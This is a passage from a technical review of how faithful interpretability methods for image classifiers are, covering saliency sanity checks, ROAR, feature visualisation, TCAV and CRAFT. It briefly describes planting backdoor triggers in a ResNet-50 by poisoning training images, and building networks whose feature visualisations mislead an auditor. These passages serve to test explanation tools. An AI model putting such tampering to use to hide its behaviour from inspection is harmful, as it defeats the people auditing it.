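In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. Random weights contain nothing learned from the training images, so a map that stays the same can't describe what the network learned. They randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet network, in 17 steps from the output down to the first layer, and repeated the test on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing.

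| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the two maps above) | Almost no change |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | The signs change, but the object stays visible |

In a companion test, a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten 0, as if the network had learned what a 0 looks like.

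The mixed result for integrated gradients comes from multiplying by the image. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in an image of a digit are white (value 1) and the rest are black (value 0). If we multiply this image by two unrelated patterns of Gaussian noise, to represent the gradients of two unrelated networks, the signed products have a correlation of zero. If we display only their absolute values, the correlation rises to 0.58 because both maps are zero on the same black background. A person comparing the two maps would see the same digit in both.

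*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) recounts a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who argued that integrated gradients passes the randomization check if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports their argument. On an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. The attribution values therefore depend on the weights, but the usual way of displaying them hides this dependence.

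Papers that propose new methods now routinely include this test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its maps, which use wavelets instead of pixels, change as the layers of a ResNet-18 are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same for a transformer designed to be interpretable.

### How an untrained network draws a convincing picture

Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the problem to convolution. They analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby responses are positive. In a uniform area, these responses all have the same sign, so the gradient is constant, and it changes only where the image does.

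For example, the untrained filter (−1, 1), applied to the row 0 0 1 1 0 0, responds positively only at the step from dark to bright. The gradient is 0 −1 1 0 0 0, which marks an edge of the object even though the filter was never trained to detect anything.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation goes further and approximately reconstructs the image. Consider one patch y of the image and many random filters wᵢ, each connected to the class score by a random weight vᵢ. Guided backpropagation keeps a filter only if it responded to the patch and its weight is positive, so the map for the patch is

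Σ max(0, vᵢ) wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ·y > 0.

As in reverse correlation, but with the roles exchanged, only the part of each random filter along y decides whether it responds, so the other parts average to zero and the sum points along y. If the weights and filter values have standard deviation c, the average term is

(c²/2π) × y/|y|.

The map therefore contains the patch itself, scaled to a standard strength. Together, the patches reproduce a version of the photograph, whatever class the user asks about. The ordinary gradient uses vᵢ in place of max(0, vᵢ). Since vᵢ is negative as often as it is positive, the average is zero and only noise remains. Discarding the negative values makes the map look clean but also removes the information about the class.

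The reconstruction needs enough filters for the perpendicular parts to cancel, and larger patches need more. Local connections help because they keep the patches small, whereas a fully connected layer has to average over the whole image. A 3 × 3 colour patch has only 27 values, so Nie and colleagues estimate that thousands of filters are enough for an accurate copy. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture of a cat than a random fully connected network with 70,000 units, even though they shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels for the fully connected network.

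Training changes the guided backpropagation map but does not make it specific to a class. The learned filters block patches, such as smooth background, that lack the patterns they respond to, so the map of a trained VGG-16 shows a cleaned-up version of the object. Randomising the final, fully connected layers barely changed this map. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but left the guided backpropagation map almost the same.

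### Objections to the randomisation test

Similar maps before and after training don't always mean that a method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only object in an MNIST image. A random network can respond to the digit too, so a faithful method might highlight it in both cases.

They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image contained a digit and possibly a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, appeared together, and only the espresso determined the label. In the examples they show, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object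 in the trained network and gave a different map for a random one.

The evidence consists of example images, but it fits Nie and colleagues' theory. If training makes the filters block baboons, guided backpropagation will leave the baboon out. The method can therefore show what the early layers let through, but it is a poor guide to why a network assigned an image to one class rather than another, which is what people usually want to learn from a map.

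Binder and colleagues object that the test favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. Researchers often compare maps by structural similarity, which depends on how the pixel values in corresponding patches vary together. Two patterns of pure noise don't vary together, so they get a nearly perfect score for "changing" when the weights do. The test has the opposite bias against Grad-CAM, presumably because its maps are smooth. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, yet its structural similarity scores on Inception stayed close to those of guided backpropagation.

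Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no upper layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activity from the lower layers also tends to dominate the sums in the randomised layers. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted sum. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry information around individual layers. Randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so even a faithful map could be expected to stay the same.

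Binder and colleagues then ranked the methods by how fast the class probability fell when they blurred the 30 regions with the highest values. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. But blurring a smooth region changes almost nothing, so any map that marks edges and texture may score well on this test. Including an edge detector as a control would have helped to check this.

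Binder and colleagues recommend using weight randomisation only to test whether a map depends on the weights at all. A map that changes more under randomisation is not necessarily better.

### Shifting the pixel values

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input in a way that could not affect the decision. They trained a network on digits with black stored as 0 and white as 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel. They made a second network for the shifted digits by replacing each constant b in the first layer with b − w·m, where w is the weights and m is the shift. Both networks have the same weights, gradients and outputs for every digit, so they argue that the two networks' maps should match.

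If a single pixel has the value 0.75 and a weight of 2, the score is 1.5, and gradient times input is also 1.5. After the shift of −1, the pixel is −0.25 and the added constant is 2, so the score is still 1.5. But gradient times input is now −0.5, so the pixel appears to be evidence against the class instead of for it.

The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Integrated gradients failed when its baseline was an image of zeros but passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data. SmoothGrad's result matched that of the method it averaged. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a checkerboard, which appeared in the integrated gradients map with either baseline. They also used a shift shaped like a hand-drawn cat, aiming to make the cat appear in the gradient times input map.

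Integrated gradients fails the test only when the baseline represents a different image in each encoding. A baseline of zero is black in one encoding and white in the other, so the two maps compare the input with different images, as in the table of cat scores. If the user adds the shift to the baseline as well, x − x′ stays the same and so does the map, even when the shift is a checkerboard. The test is a good check on software that chooses a baseline automatically, but passing it is weak evidence that a map describes the network, since an edge detector would also pass for a uniform shift.

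### Removing pixels and retraining

If a map ranks the important pixels first, deleting those pixels should reduce the classifier's performance most. But deletions, like masks, make the image unlike those the network was trained on. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids this problem. Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim introduced it in 2019 in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new network on the altered training images, and measured its accuracy on the altered test images.

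Photographs contain a lot of redundant information. A ResNet-50 retrained on ImageNet photographs with 90% of their pixels deleted at random still classified about 64% correctly, compared with about 77% for the originals. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and sometimes worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat the random ranking. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

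ROAR measures how much information the remaining pixels contain about the class, which can differ from what the original network used. Suppose two pixels always carry the same evidence and a network uses only the left one. A faithful map marks the left pixel. A new network trained without it learns to use the right pixel and loses no accuracy, so the faithful map gets the same score as a map of irrelevant pixels.

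The outline of the deleted area can also reveal the image's class, as a mask's outline can. Rong and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, and proposed filling the deleted area with estimates from neighbouring pixels so that retraining would be unnecessary. A poor ROAR score is therefore weak evidence against a map, though it does count against any claim that the map has found the only pixels that matter.

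### Planting a known flaw

An experimenter who plants a flaw in a network knows roughly where a correct map should be bright. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted flaws in a ResNet-50 that let small pictures change its labels. A smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a clownfish made it label the photograph "albatross" 93.3% of the time. A green star made it label wallets as orangutans, but did not affect its labels for other objects.

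To plant these triggers, they pasted a 64 × 64 patch into one in every 3,000 training photographs and changed the label. They varied the patch's position, colours and noise, and blurred its edges so that the network could not learn to detect a sharp border instead. Unlike Borji and Lin's marks, these patches could appear anywhere, so an average template would probably not show them.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods on 100 photographs containing a patch, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They correlated each map with a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and included an edge detector for comparison.

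Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient map, LIME and three other methods that alter or remove parts of the input did slightly better than it on average. The rest, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, did not.

This is the most direct test here because the trigger is known to control the answer. But the scoring favours some kinds of map. A map confined to the patch would get a correlation of zero if its positive and negative values balanced. A map that highlighted only the smiley's eyes would also score poorly, even if the eyes were all the network used. Occlusion covers the photograph with blocks, which match a square patch well. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion can miss features that are very small, very large or spread over several places.

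The planted flaws were also easier to detect than most real ones. The association was strong, and the experimenters gave every method photographs that contained the trigger. Someone investigating an unknown flaw may not have any such photographs.

Tests with people have been no more encouraging. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt review two studies in which people used maps to predict a network's answers. The maps did not improve predictions in one study, which used questions about pictures, and helped only slightly with new images in the other. Morcos and Leavitt suggest that the maps may seem meaningful because they emphasise edges, which also stand out to people.

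### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that some failures are unavoidable for methods that have both completeness and linearity. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP (a family of methods based on the Shapley value) have both properties.

An image with a single pixel shows where the difficulty lies. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel 1, and compare two classifiers:

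| | f(x) = x | f(x) = 4x − 3x² |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Score at 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.17 |

Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, because there is only one pixel. But slightly darkening that pixel lowers the first score and raises the second, so the direction of the change can't be predicted from the map.

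The theorem extends this to larger inputs. Suppose someone uses only the map to decide whether a small increase in a feature raises the score. Let p be the worst-case chance of recognising that it does, and q the worst-case chance of recognising that it does not, over all models in a sufficiently flexible class. Then

p + q ≤ 1.

Someone who ignored the map and tossed a coin would achieve p + q = 1. Neural networks easily meet the flexibility condition. Bilodeau and colleagues derive similar limits on finding spurious features and on advising people how to change a decision.

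The theorem rules out a guarantee that works for every network. The maps may still be informative for the networks people actually train, which may be much better behaved than the worst case. The theorem is also consistent with completeness. Integrated gradients still correctly divides the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to read the result as a prediction about small changes. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient by definition measures the effect of very small changes, but it can mislead about slightly larger ones, as the rapid ripple in the previous section showed.

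Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it on the model. In the example, running the second classifier at 0.9 answers the question.

### Networks whose gradients look meaningful

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that networks with adversarial training can have gradient maps that look like drawings of the object. In this training, an algorithm changes each image by up to a small amount ε per pixel to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly.

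A linear classifier shows why this cleans up the gradient. Suppose one pixel differs strongly between two classes, averaging +2 in one and −2 in the other, while 100 other pixels differ weakly, averaging ±0.2. Each pixel has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and an attacker may change every pixel by 0.4.

| Template | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
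| All 101 pixels, weighted by their averages | 99.8% | 39% |
| The strong pixel only | 97.7% | 94.5% |

The weak pixels help on ordinary images, but the attacker can reverse all of them at once. If μᵢ is the size of a pixel's average, the best template under attack gives that pixel a weight proportional to μᵢ − ε, or zero if the difference is negative. Adversarial training therefore removes the scattered weak evidence and keeps the strong evidence, which people are also more likely to notice.

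Both gradients in this example are exactly right. The speckled one comes from an ordinary network that uses speckled evidence, and the clean one comes from an adversarially trained network. If a method passes the other tests, a map that looks meaningful can therefore be good evidence that the network relies on visible features. But whether a map looks meaningful or speckled is not evidence of how good the method is. The adversarially trained network's clean gradients do not explain the ordinary network.

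*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2021) points out that even the plain gradient can look meaningful without reflecting how the classifier decides. If we add the same function g(x) to every class score, the softmax probabilities don't change, so the classifier makes the same decisions with the same confidence, but each gradient gains the term ∇g(x). For example, if g(x) = 100 c·x, where c is a picture of a cat, the gradient of every class score now looks like a cat. The gradient of the difference between two class scores doesn't change, because the added term cancels, so it is the safer map for a question such as "why a wolf and not a dog?"

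### The 2026 audit across architectures

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026), Jia, Zhao and Li tested how much the result of a faithfulness test depends on the network and the test's settings. They trained four networks to sort 64 × 64 maps of defects on silicon wafers into nine classes. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny is an ordinary vision transformer, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer that produces progressively smaller feature maps, like a convolutional network.

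They used the deletion score that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. It averages the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed from most to least important, so a lower score is better. They used Grad-CAM for the three networks with feature maps and attention rollout for ViT-Tiny. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final classification vector.

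| Network and its usual method | Random order | Usual method | RISE | Usual method, blurring instead of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | not given | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM ranked pixels no better than chance. For ResNet18, it put nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner of every wafer. A likely reason is that the last feature map of such a network has only about 2 × 2 cells for an image this small, so Grad-CAM can do little more than choose a quadrant. Coarseness isn't the whole explanation, though, because Grad-CAM scored 0.49, also about chance, on ViT-Tiny, which has a 16 × 16 grid of patches.

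RISE did far better on all four networks. It had an advantage because it hides pixels by setting them to zero, which is also how the test deletes them. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, attention rollout fell from first place to third and ResNet18 with Grad-CAM came first. They suggest that blurring a small cluster of defects may leave enough of it visible for the classifier to recognise.

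A second data set, in which the networks had to tell good industrial products from defective ones in colour photographs, reversed more of the results. Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks with feature maps, by 0.41 to 0.89 on ResNet18, for example. RISE may have failed because blacked-out areas can look like defects. If every masked photograph seems defective, the scores barely vary and the map is mostly noise. Maps that located the defects well did not necessarily show what the network had used. ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlapped the real defects more than any other network's usual maps, yet had the worst deletion score of the four.

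Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a specific combination of network, method and way of deleting pixels. They recommend reporting all three, along with the score of a random ranking. Their second experiment used one training run per network, so its exact ranking could change with more runs. The reversals are still a reason to be cautious about any new method, including DAVE, that scores best on a single deletion test.

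### Which methods pass which tests

The table below combines these results. "By design" marks entries that follow from how the method works, without an experiment.

| Method | Depends on the weights | Survives a uniform pixel shift | Beats a random ranking in ROAR | Finds planted patches better than an edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly, on average |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | Yes | No, but its squared version does | Not tested |
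| Integrated gradients | Yes, if the map keeps its signs | If the baseline shifts too | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely on ordinary photographs | Yes | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes, by design | Not tested | Only the guided version tested: no |
| Occlusion | Yes, by design | If the fill colour shifts too, by design | Not tested | Yes |
| LIME | Yes, by design | If the fill colour shifts too, by design | Not tested | Slightly, on average |
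| RISE | Yes, by design | If the fill colour shifts too, by design | Not tested | Not tested |

Guided backpropagation has the weakest claim to faithfulness, because theory explains its failure and several experiments confirm it. Occlusion has the strongest claim, but largely because its map only records how the network's output changed when each part of the photograph was covered. That record is accurate for the square size and fill colour used, but it is a less certain guide to what the network would do if the object were absent.

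## Explaining a classifier by its internal features

A sensitivity map shows where the evidence is but not what the network detected there. In a convolutional network, researchers can study what is detected separately, because each filter applies the same detector at every position. Where the detector responds depends on the image, but the network's weights determine what it responds to, so researchers who work out what a filter's feature map, or channel, detects can use the answer for every image.

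If the network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, its channels also account for the class score exactly:

f(x) = b + Σₖ wₖ Āₖ(x),

where Āₖ is the average of channel k over all positions and wₖ is its weight for the class. Suppose a very small wolf classifier has three channels and b = 0.

| Channel | Average activity | Weight for "wolf" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
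| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The score is 5.6, and nearly all of it comes from channel 1. If the animal moves, the averages and contributions stay the same. But the table doesn't show whether channel 1 detects a wolf's ears or the snow behind it. Real layers have hundreds of channels, and the score rarely comes mostly from one of them.

### Feature visualisation

One way to find out what a channel detects is to create an image that excites it strongly. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied it throughout GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network also known as Inception-V1. The procedure has four steps:

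1. Choose what to maximise, usually the activity of one channel over all positions.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random, and compute the gradient of the channel's activity with respect to the pixels.
4. Change the image a little in the direction of the gradient, and return to step 3.

Following the gradient from one starting image avoids the cancellation that ruins reverse correlation, which averages over many images. For example, the four-pixel ring detector scores the sharpest drop from one pixel to the next. In the noise image (0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0), that drop is after the second pixel, so the gradient is (0, 1, −1, 0). One step of size 1 gives (0.1, 1.5, −0.8, 0), and further steps strengthen the same pattern. Another starting image would produce the same pattern, though possibly in a different place.

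Without the random changes in step 3, the result is usually an unreadable image of fine, meaningless texture. Olah and colleagues trace part of this texture to layers that skip positions. For example, if a unit adds up every second pixel in a row of eight, its gradient is 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0, and changing the pixels along it adds stripes. Shifting the row by one pixel gives 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1. Averaged over both positions, the gradient is ½ everywhere, so the stripes disappear.

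The random changes therefore add the assumption that the interesting part of a feature survives small movements. If a channel responds to stripes aligned with the network's sampling grid, the finished image will not show this.

Other remedies make other assumptions. Penalising fine detail also suppresses genuine edges. Restricting the search to images from a trained generator gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the classifier and which from the generator. Reverse correlation had the same drawback when the noise was built from digits.

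A single optimised image can also show only one of the things that activate a channel. One visualisation in GoogLeNet contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, penalising similarity between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. The photographs that activated the channel supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur.

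Sometimes no single description fits a unit. Another unit in GoogLeNet responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such units polysemantic, which means "having several meanings".

### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

If a visualisation shows what excites a unit, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how changing a photograph will affect the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with channels from GoogLeNet in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw nine reference images for a channel, then two copies of a photograph that excited it. Each copy had a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the channel's response most, and in the other where it reduced the response least. Participants had to choose the copy that still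 excited the channel more.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 68% |
| Photographs, mixtures of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |
| Chance | 50% |

The visualisations helped, but no more than ordinary photographs that excited the channel. Participants could also have done fairly well without knowing anything about the channel. They would have scored 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, or by always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied area.

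Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored 69% with visualisations and 73% with photographs. However, a square of fixed size is a crude way to remove a feature. The channels also came from many layers, so some may not have had a simple description. Accuracy varied a lot between channels and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects.

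### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations had nothing to do with how they classified photographs. In one design, F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is a unit that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualisation. With a large constant k, the arrangement amounts to

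A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

For a photograph, the first term is zero, so A equals F. During visualisation, the second term is zero, so A equals D. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues changed the visualisations of every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

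This matters most to an outside auditor who can't rule out tampering. In ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that visualisations and photographs produce in each layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two photographs of different classes scored 0. Through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet, visualisations of a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of other classes did, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

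Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a synthetic image of a cat needn't have the colours and lighting of a photograph. The low similarity in the middle layers is more worrying, since those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects. But the test covered only visualisations of whole classes, so visualisations of individual channels may be closer to photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the inputs that activate a unit most and least do not, in general, determine how it responds to other inputs. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at x = 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.11. The researchers recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at real photographs as well.

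### Scoring units automatically

Tests with people are too expensive for whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each unit, their Machine Interpretability Score uses two sets of example images, E⁺ and E⁻, which excite the unit most and least, and two further images, q⁺ and q⁻, one from each extreme. DreamSim has to match each further image to the right set.

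If s(q, E) is the average similarity between an image and a set, the evidence for the right match is

m = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)].

The function 1/(1 + e^(−αm)) converts m into a probability of answering correctly, with the constant α fitted to a small sample of human results. The score is the average probability over 20 such tasks.

The measure correlated at 0.80 with human results for individual units, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. The researchers also used it to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and tests with 236 people then confirmed the predictions.

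Earlier human studies covered 767 units in nine networks, while the automatic score covered more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. However, the networks also differed in design and training data, so this correlation does not establish that accuracy requires features that are hard to interpret.

A high score means only that the images at each extreme look alike. The unit may not affect any decision, and its moderate responses may have a different cause from its strongest ones.

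### Concept vectors

Instead of asking what a unit detects, a researcher can start with a concept, such as stripes, and ask whether the classifier is sensitive to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for this called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors:

1. Collect images of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. In one of their experiments, 30 images of each concept were enough.
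2. Run both sets through the network as far as a chosen layer and record the activity.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. Its template v is the concept vector, which points from "random" towards "striped".
4. For each photograph x of a class such as "zebra", compute how fast the class score rises when the layer's activity moves slightly along v.
5. Report the proportion of the photographs for which the score rises.

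If g(x) is the activity in the layer and h is the rest of the network, the rate in step 4 is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · v.

Any two sets of images produce some vector, even if neither has a common theme. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its proportion differs reliably from 0.5.

Because TCAV uses a gradient, it has the same problem with saturation as a gradient map. Suppose the zebra score equals the stripe activity up to a maximum of 3, and four zebra photographs have stripe activity of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The derivative is 1 for the first two and 0 for the others, so the TCAV score is 0.5. The concept would fail the test even though the classifier uses only stripes. The TCAV score also depends only on the sign of S. If the layer feeds into global average pooling and a linear layer,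 S is the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 0 or 1, however small the effect.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions written in them. They varied how often the caption was right, then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see how much each network relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. When 50 people looked at sensitivity maps from integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, they correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

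TCAV also helped explain errors in a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The network often graded mild cases too high, and TCAV showed that its mild grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up.

However, a concept vector can represent more than the concept it is labelled with. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated images of coloured and textured shapes, so they knew which properties defined each class. In one training set, triangles were the only red shapes. By TCAV's measure, the class "striped triangles" was sensitive to red. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it probably did not use red; the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar.

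A concept's measured influence also depends on the choice of layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Such complete disagreement was rare, but results differed substantially between layers for 14% of the combinations of class and concept in an ImageNet network. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking whether vectors for related concepts resemble each other.

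### Concept detectors that depend on position

The linear classifier in step 3 can also serve as a detector that reports whether an image contains the concept. If it reads a convolutional layer, its answer may change when the image shifts, even if the network's class score does not. Kim and colleagues flatten the layer into one long list, so the detector has a separate weight for each channel at each position. It computes

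Σᵤ vᵤ · Aᵤ + constant,

where Aᵤ is the activity of all the channels at position u. A shift moves the activity to positions that may have different weights.

For example, the filter for the row of eight pixels from the start of the report detects two bright pixels side by side. Suppose every example of the concept had this pattern on the left, so the detector learned to use only the first three positions. The detector outputs "yes" if its total is above 2.

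| | Pattern on the left | Pattern three pixels further right |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1 2 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 0 |
| Detector with weights 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 4, yes | 0, no |
| Detector that reads the sum over positions | 4, yes | 4, yes |

This is why the concept detectors that Crabbé and van der Schaar tested gave consistent answers after global pooling but not before it.

The TCAV score can be stable even if the detector isn't. For a layer just before global average pooling, the class score has the same gradient w at each of the Z positions, apart from the factor 1/Z, so

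S = (1/Z) Σᵤ w · vᵤ.

The result depends only on the sum of the detector's weights over positions. A vector for "stripes on the left" and one for "stripes on the right" would give the same result if their weights had the same sum.

To check for dependence on position, Nicolson and colleagues compute the length of vᵤ at each position and display the lengths as a map. The average map was uniform when the examples had stripes all over the image. When a concept appeared on only one side of the examples, the map was near zero on the other side.

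They also used position-dependent vectors to test classifiers. A network they trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left" was sensitive to stripes on the left but showed no reliable sensitivity to stripes on the right. This test shows whether a classifier treats one concept the same everywhere, whereas shifting the whole image would move every concept at once. They found preliminary evidence that concept vectors in transformers can also depend on position.

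### Finding concepts by factorisation

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead extracts concepts from the network's own activity. It collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, and cuts many crops from them. It then enlarges each crop to full size, runs it through the network, and averages each channel over all positions. The results form a table A, with one row per crop and one column per channel.

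CRAFT then approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Each column of W is a concept, described by how strongly it activates each channel. Each row of U gives how much of each concept is in one crop. Here is an example with three crops, three channels and two concepts.

| Crop | Channel activity | Amount of concept 1, (1, 1, 0) | Amount of concept 2, (0, 0, 1) |
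|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 2 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 0 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 1 1 3 | 1 | 3 |

Because the amount of each concept in a crop can't be negative, concepts can't cancel each other, which makes it easier to read the crop as a sum of parts.

Averaging over positions keeps the same concept from appearing several times. Fel and colleagues note that an earlier factorisation method, which kept positions separate, treated grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. CRAFT discards position when finding concepts, then recovers it by computing a sensitivity map for each concept in a particular photograph.

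CRAFT measures a concept's importance by varying the amounts of all the concepts and finding the share of the resulting variation in the class score that involves that concept, alone or in combination with others. This share is called the total Sobol index. It reflects large changes, so it can detect evidence that a derivative misses because of saturation. If a concept seems to be a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activity in an earlier layer, where the parts may still be separate.

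One network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". Fel and colleagues named the two main concepts CRAFT found "dirt" and "ski pants", and suggested that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow. An ordinary sensitivity map highlighted parts of the picture but did not suggest this explanation. In two of three test scenarios, CRAFT helped people predict a network's answers significantly better than sensitivity maps did.

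People still named the directions by looking at crops. The factorisation found a direction shared by the astronaut's legs and other images labelled "shovel", but it could equally represent thick, creased fabric.

### Sparse autoencoders

Factorising one class at a time gives a handful of concepts, while a sparse autoencoder learns thousands from a layer's activity on a whole collection of images. Researchers developed the method partly to deal with polysemantic units, which a network may produce when it has more features to represent than units. The network can then assign each feature a direction in the space of unit activity, with directions that overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works if only a few features are active at a time.

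Take a layer with two units that has to represent three features. It could use the directions

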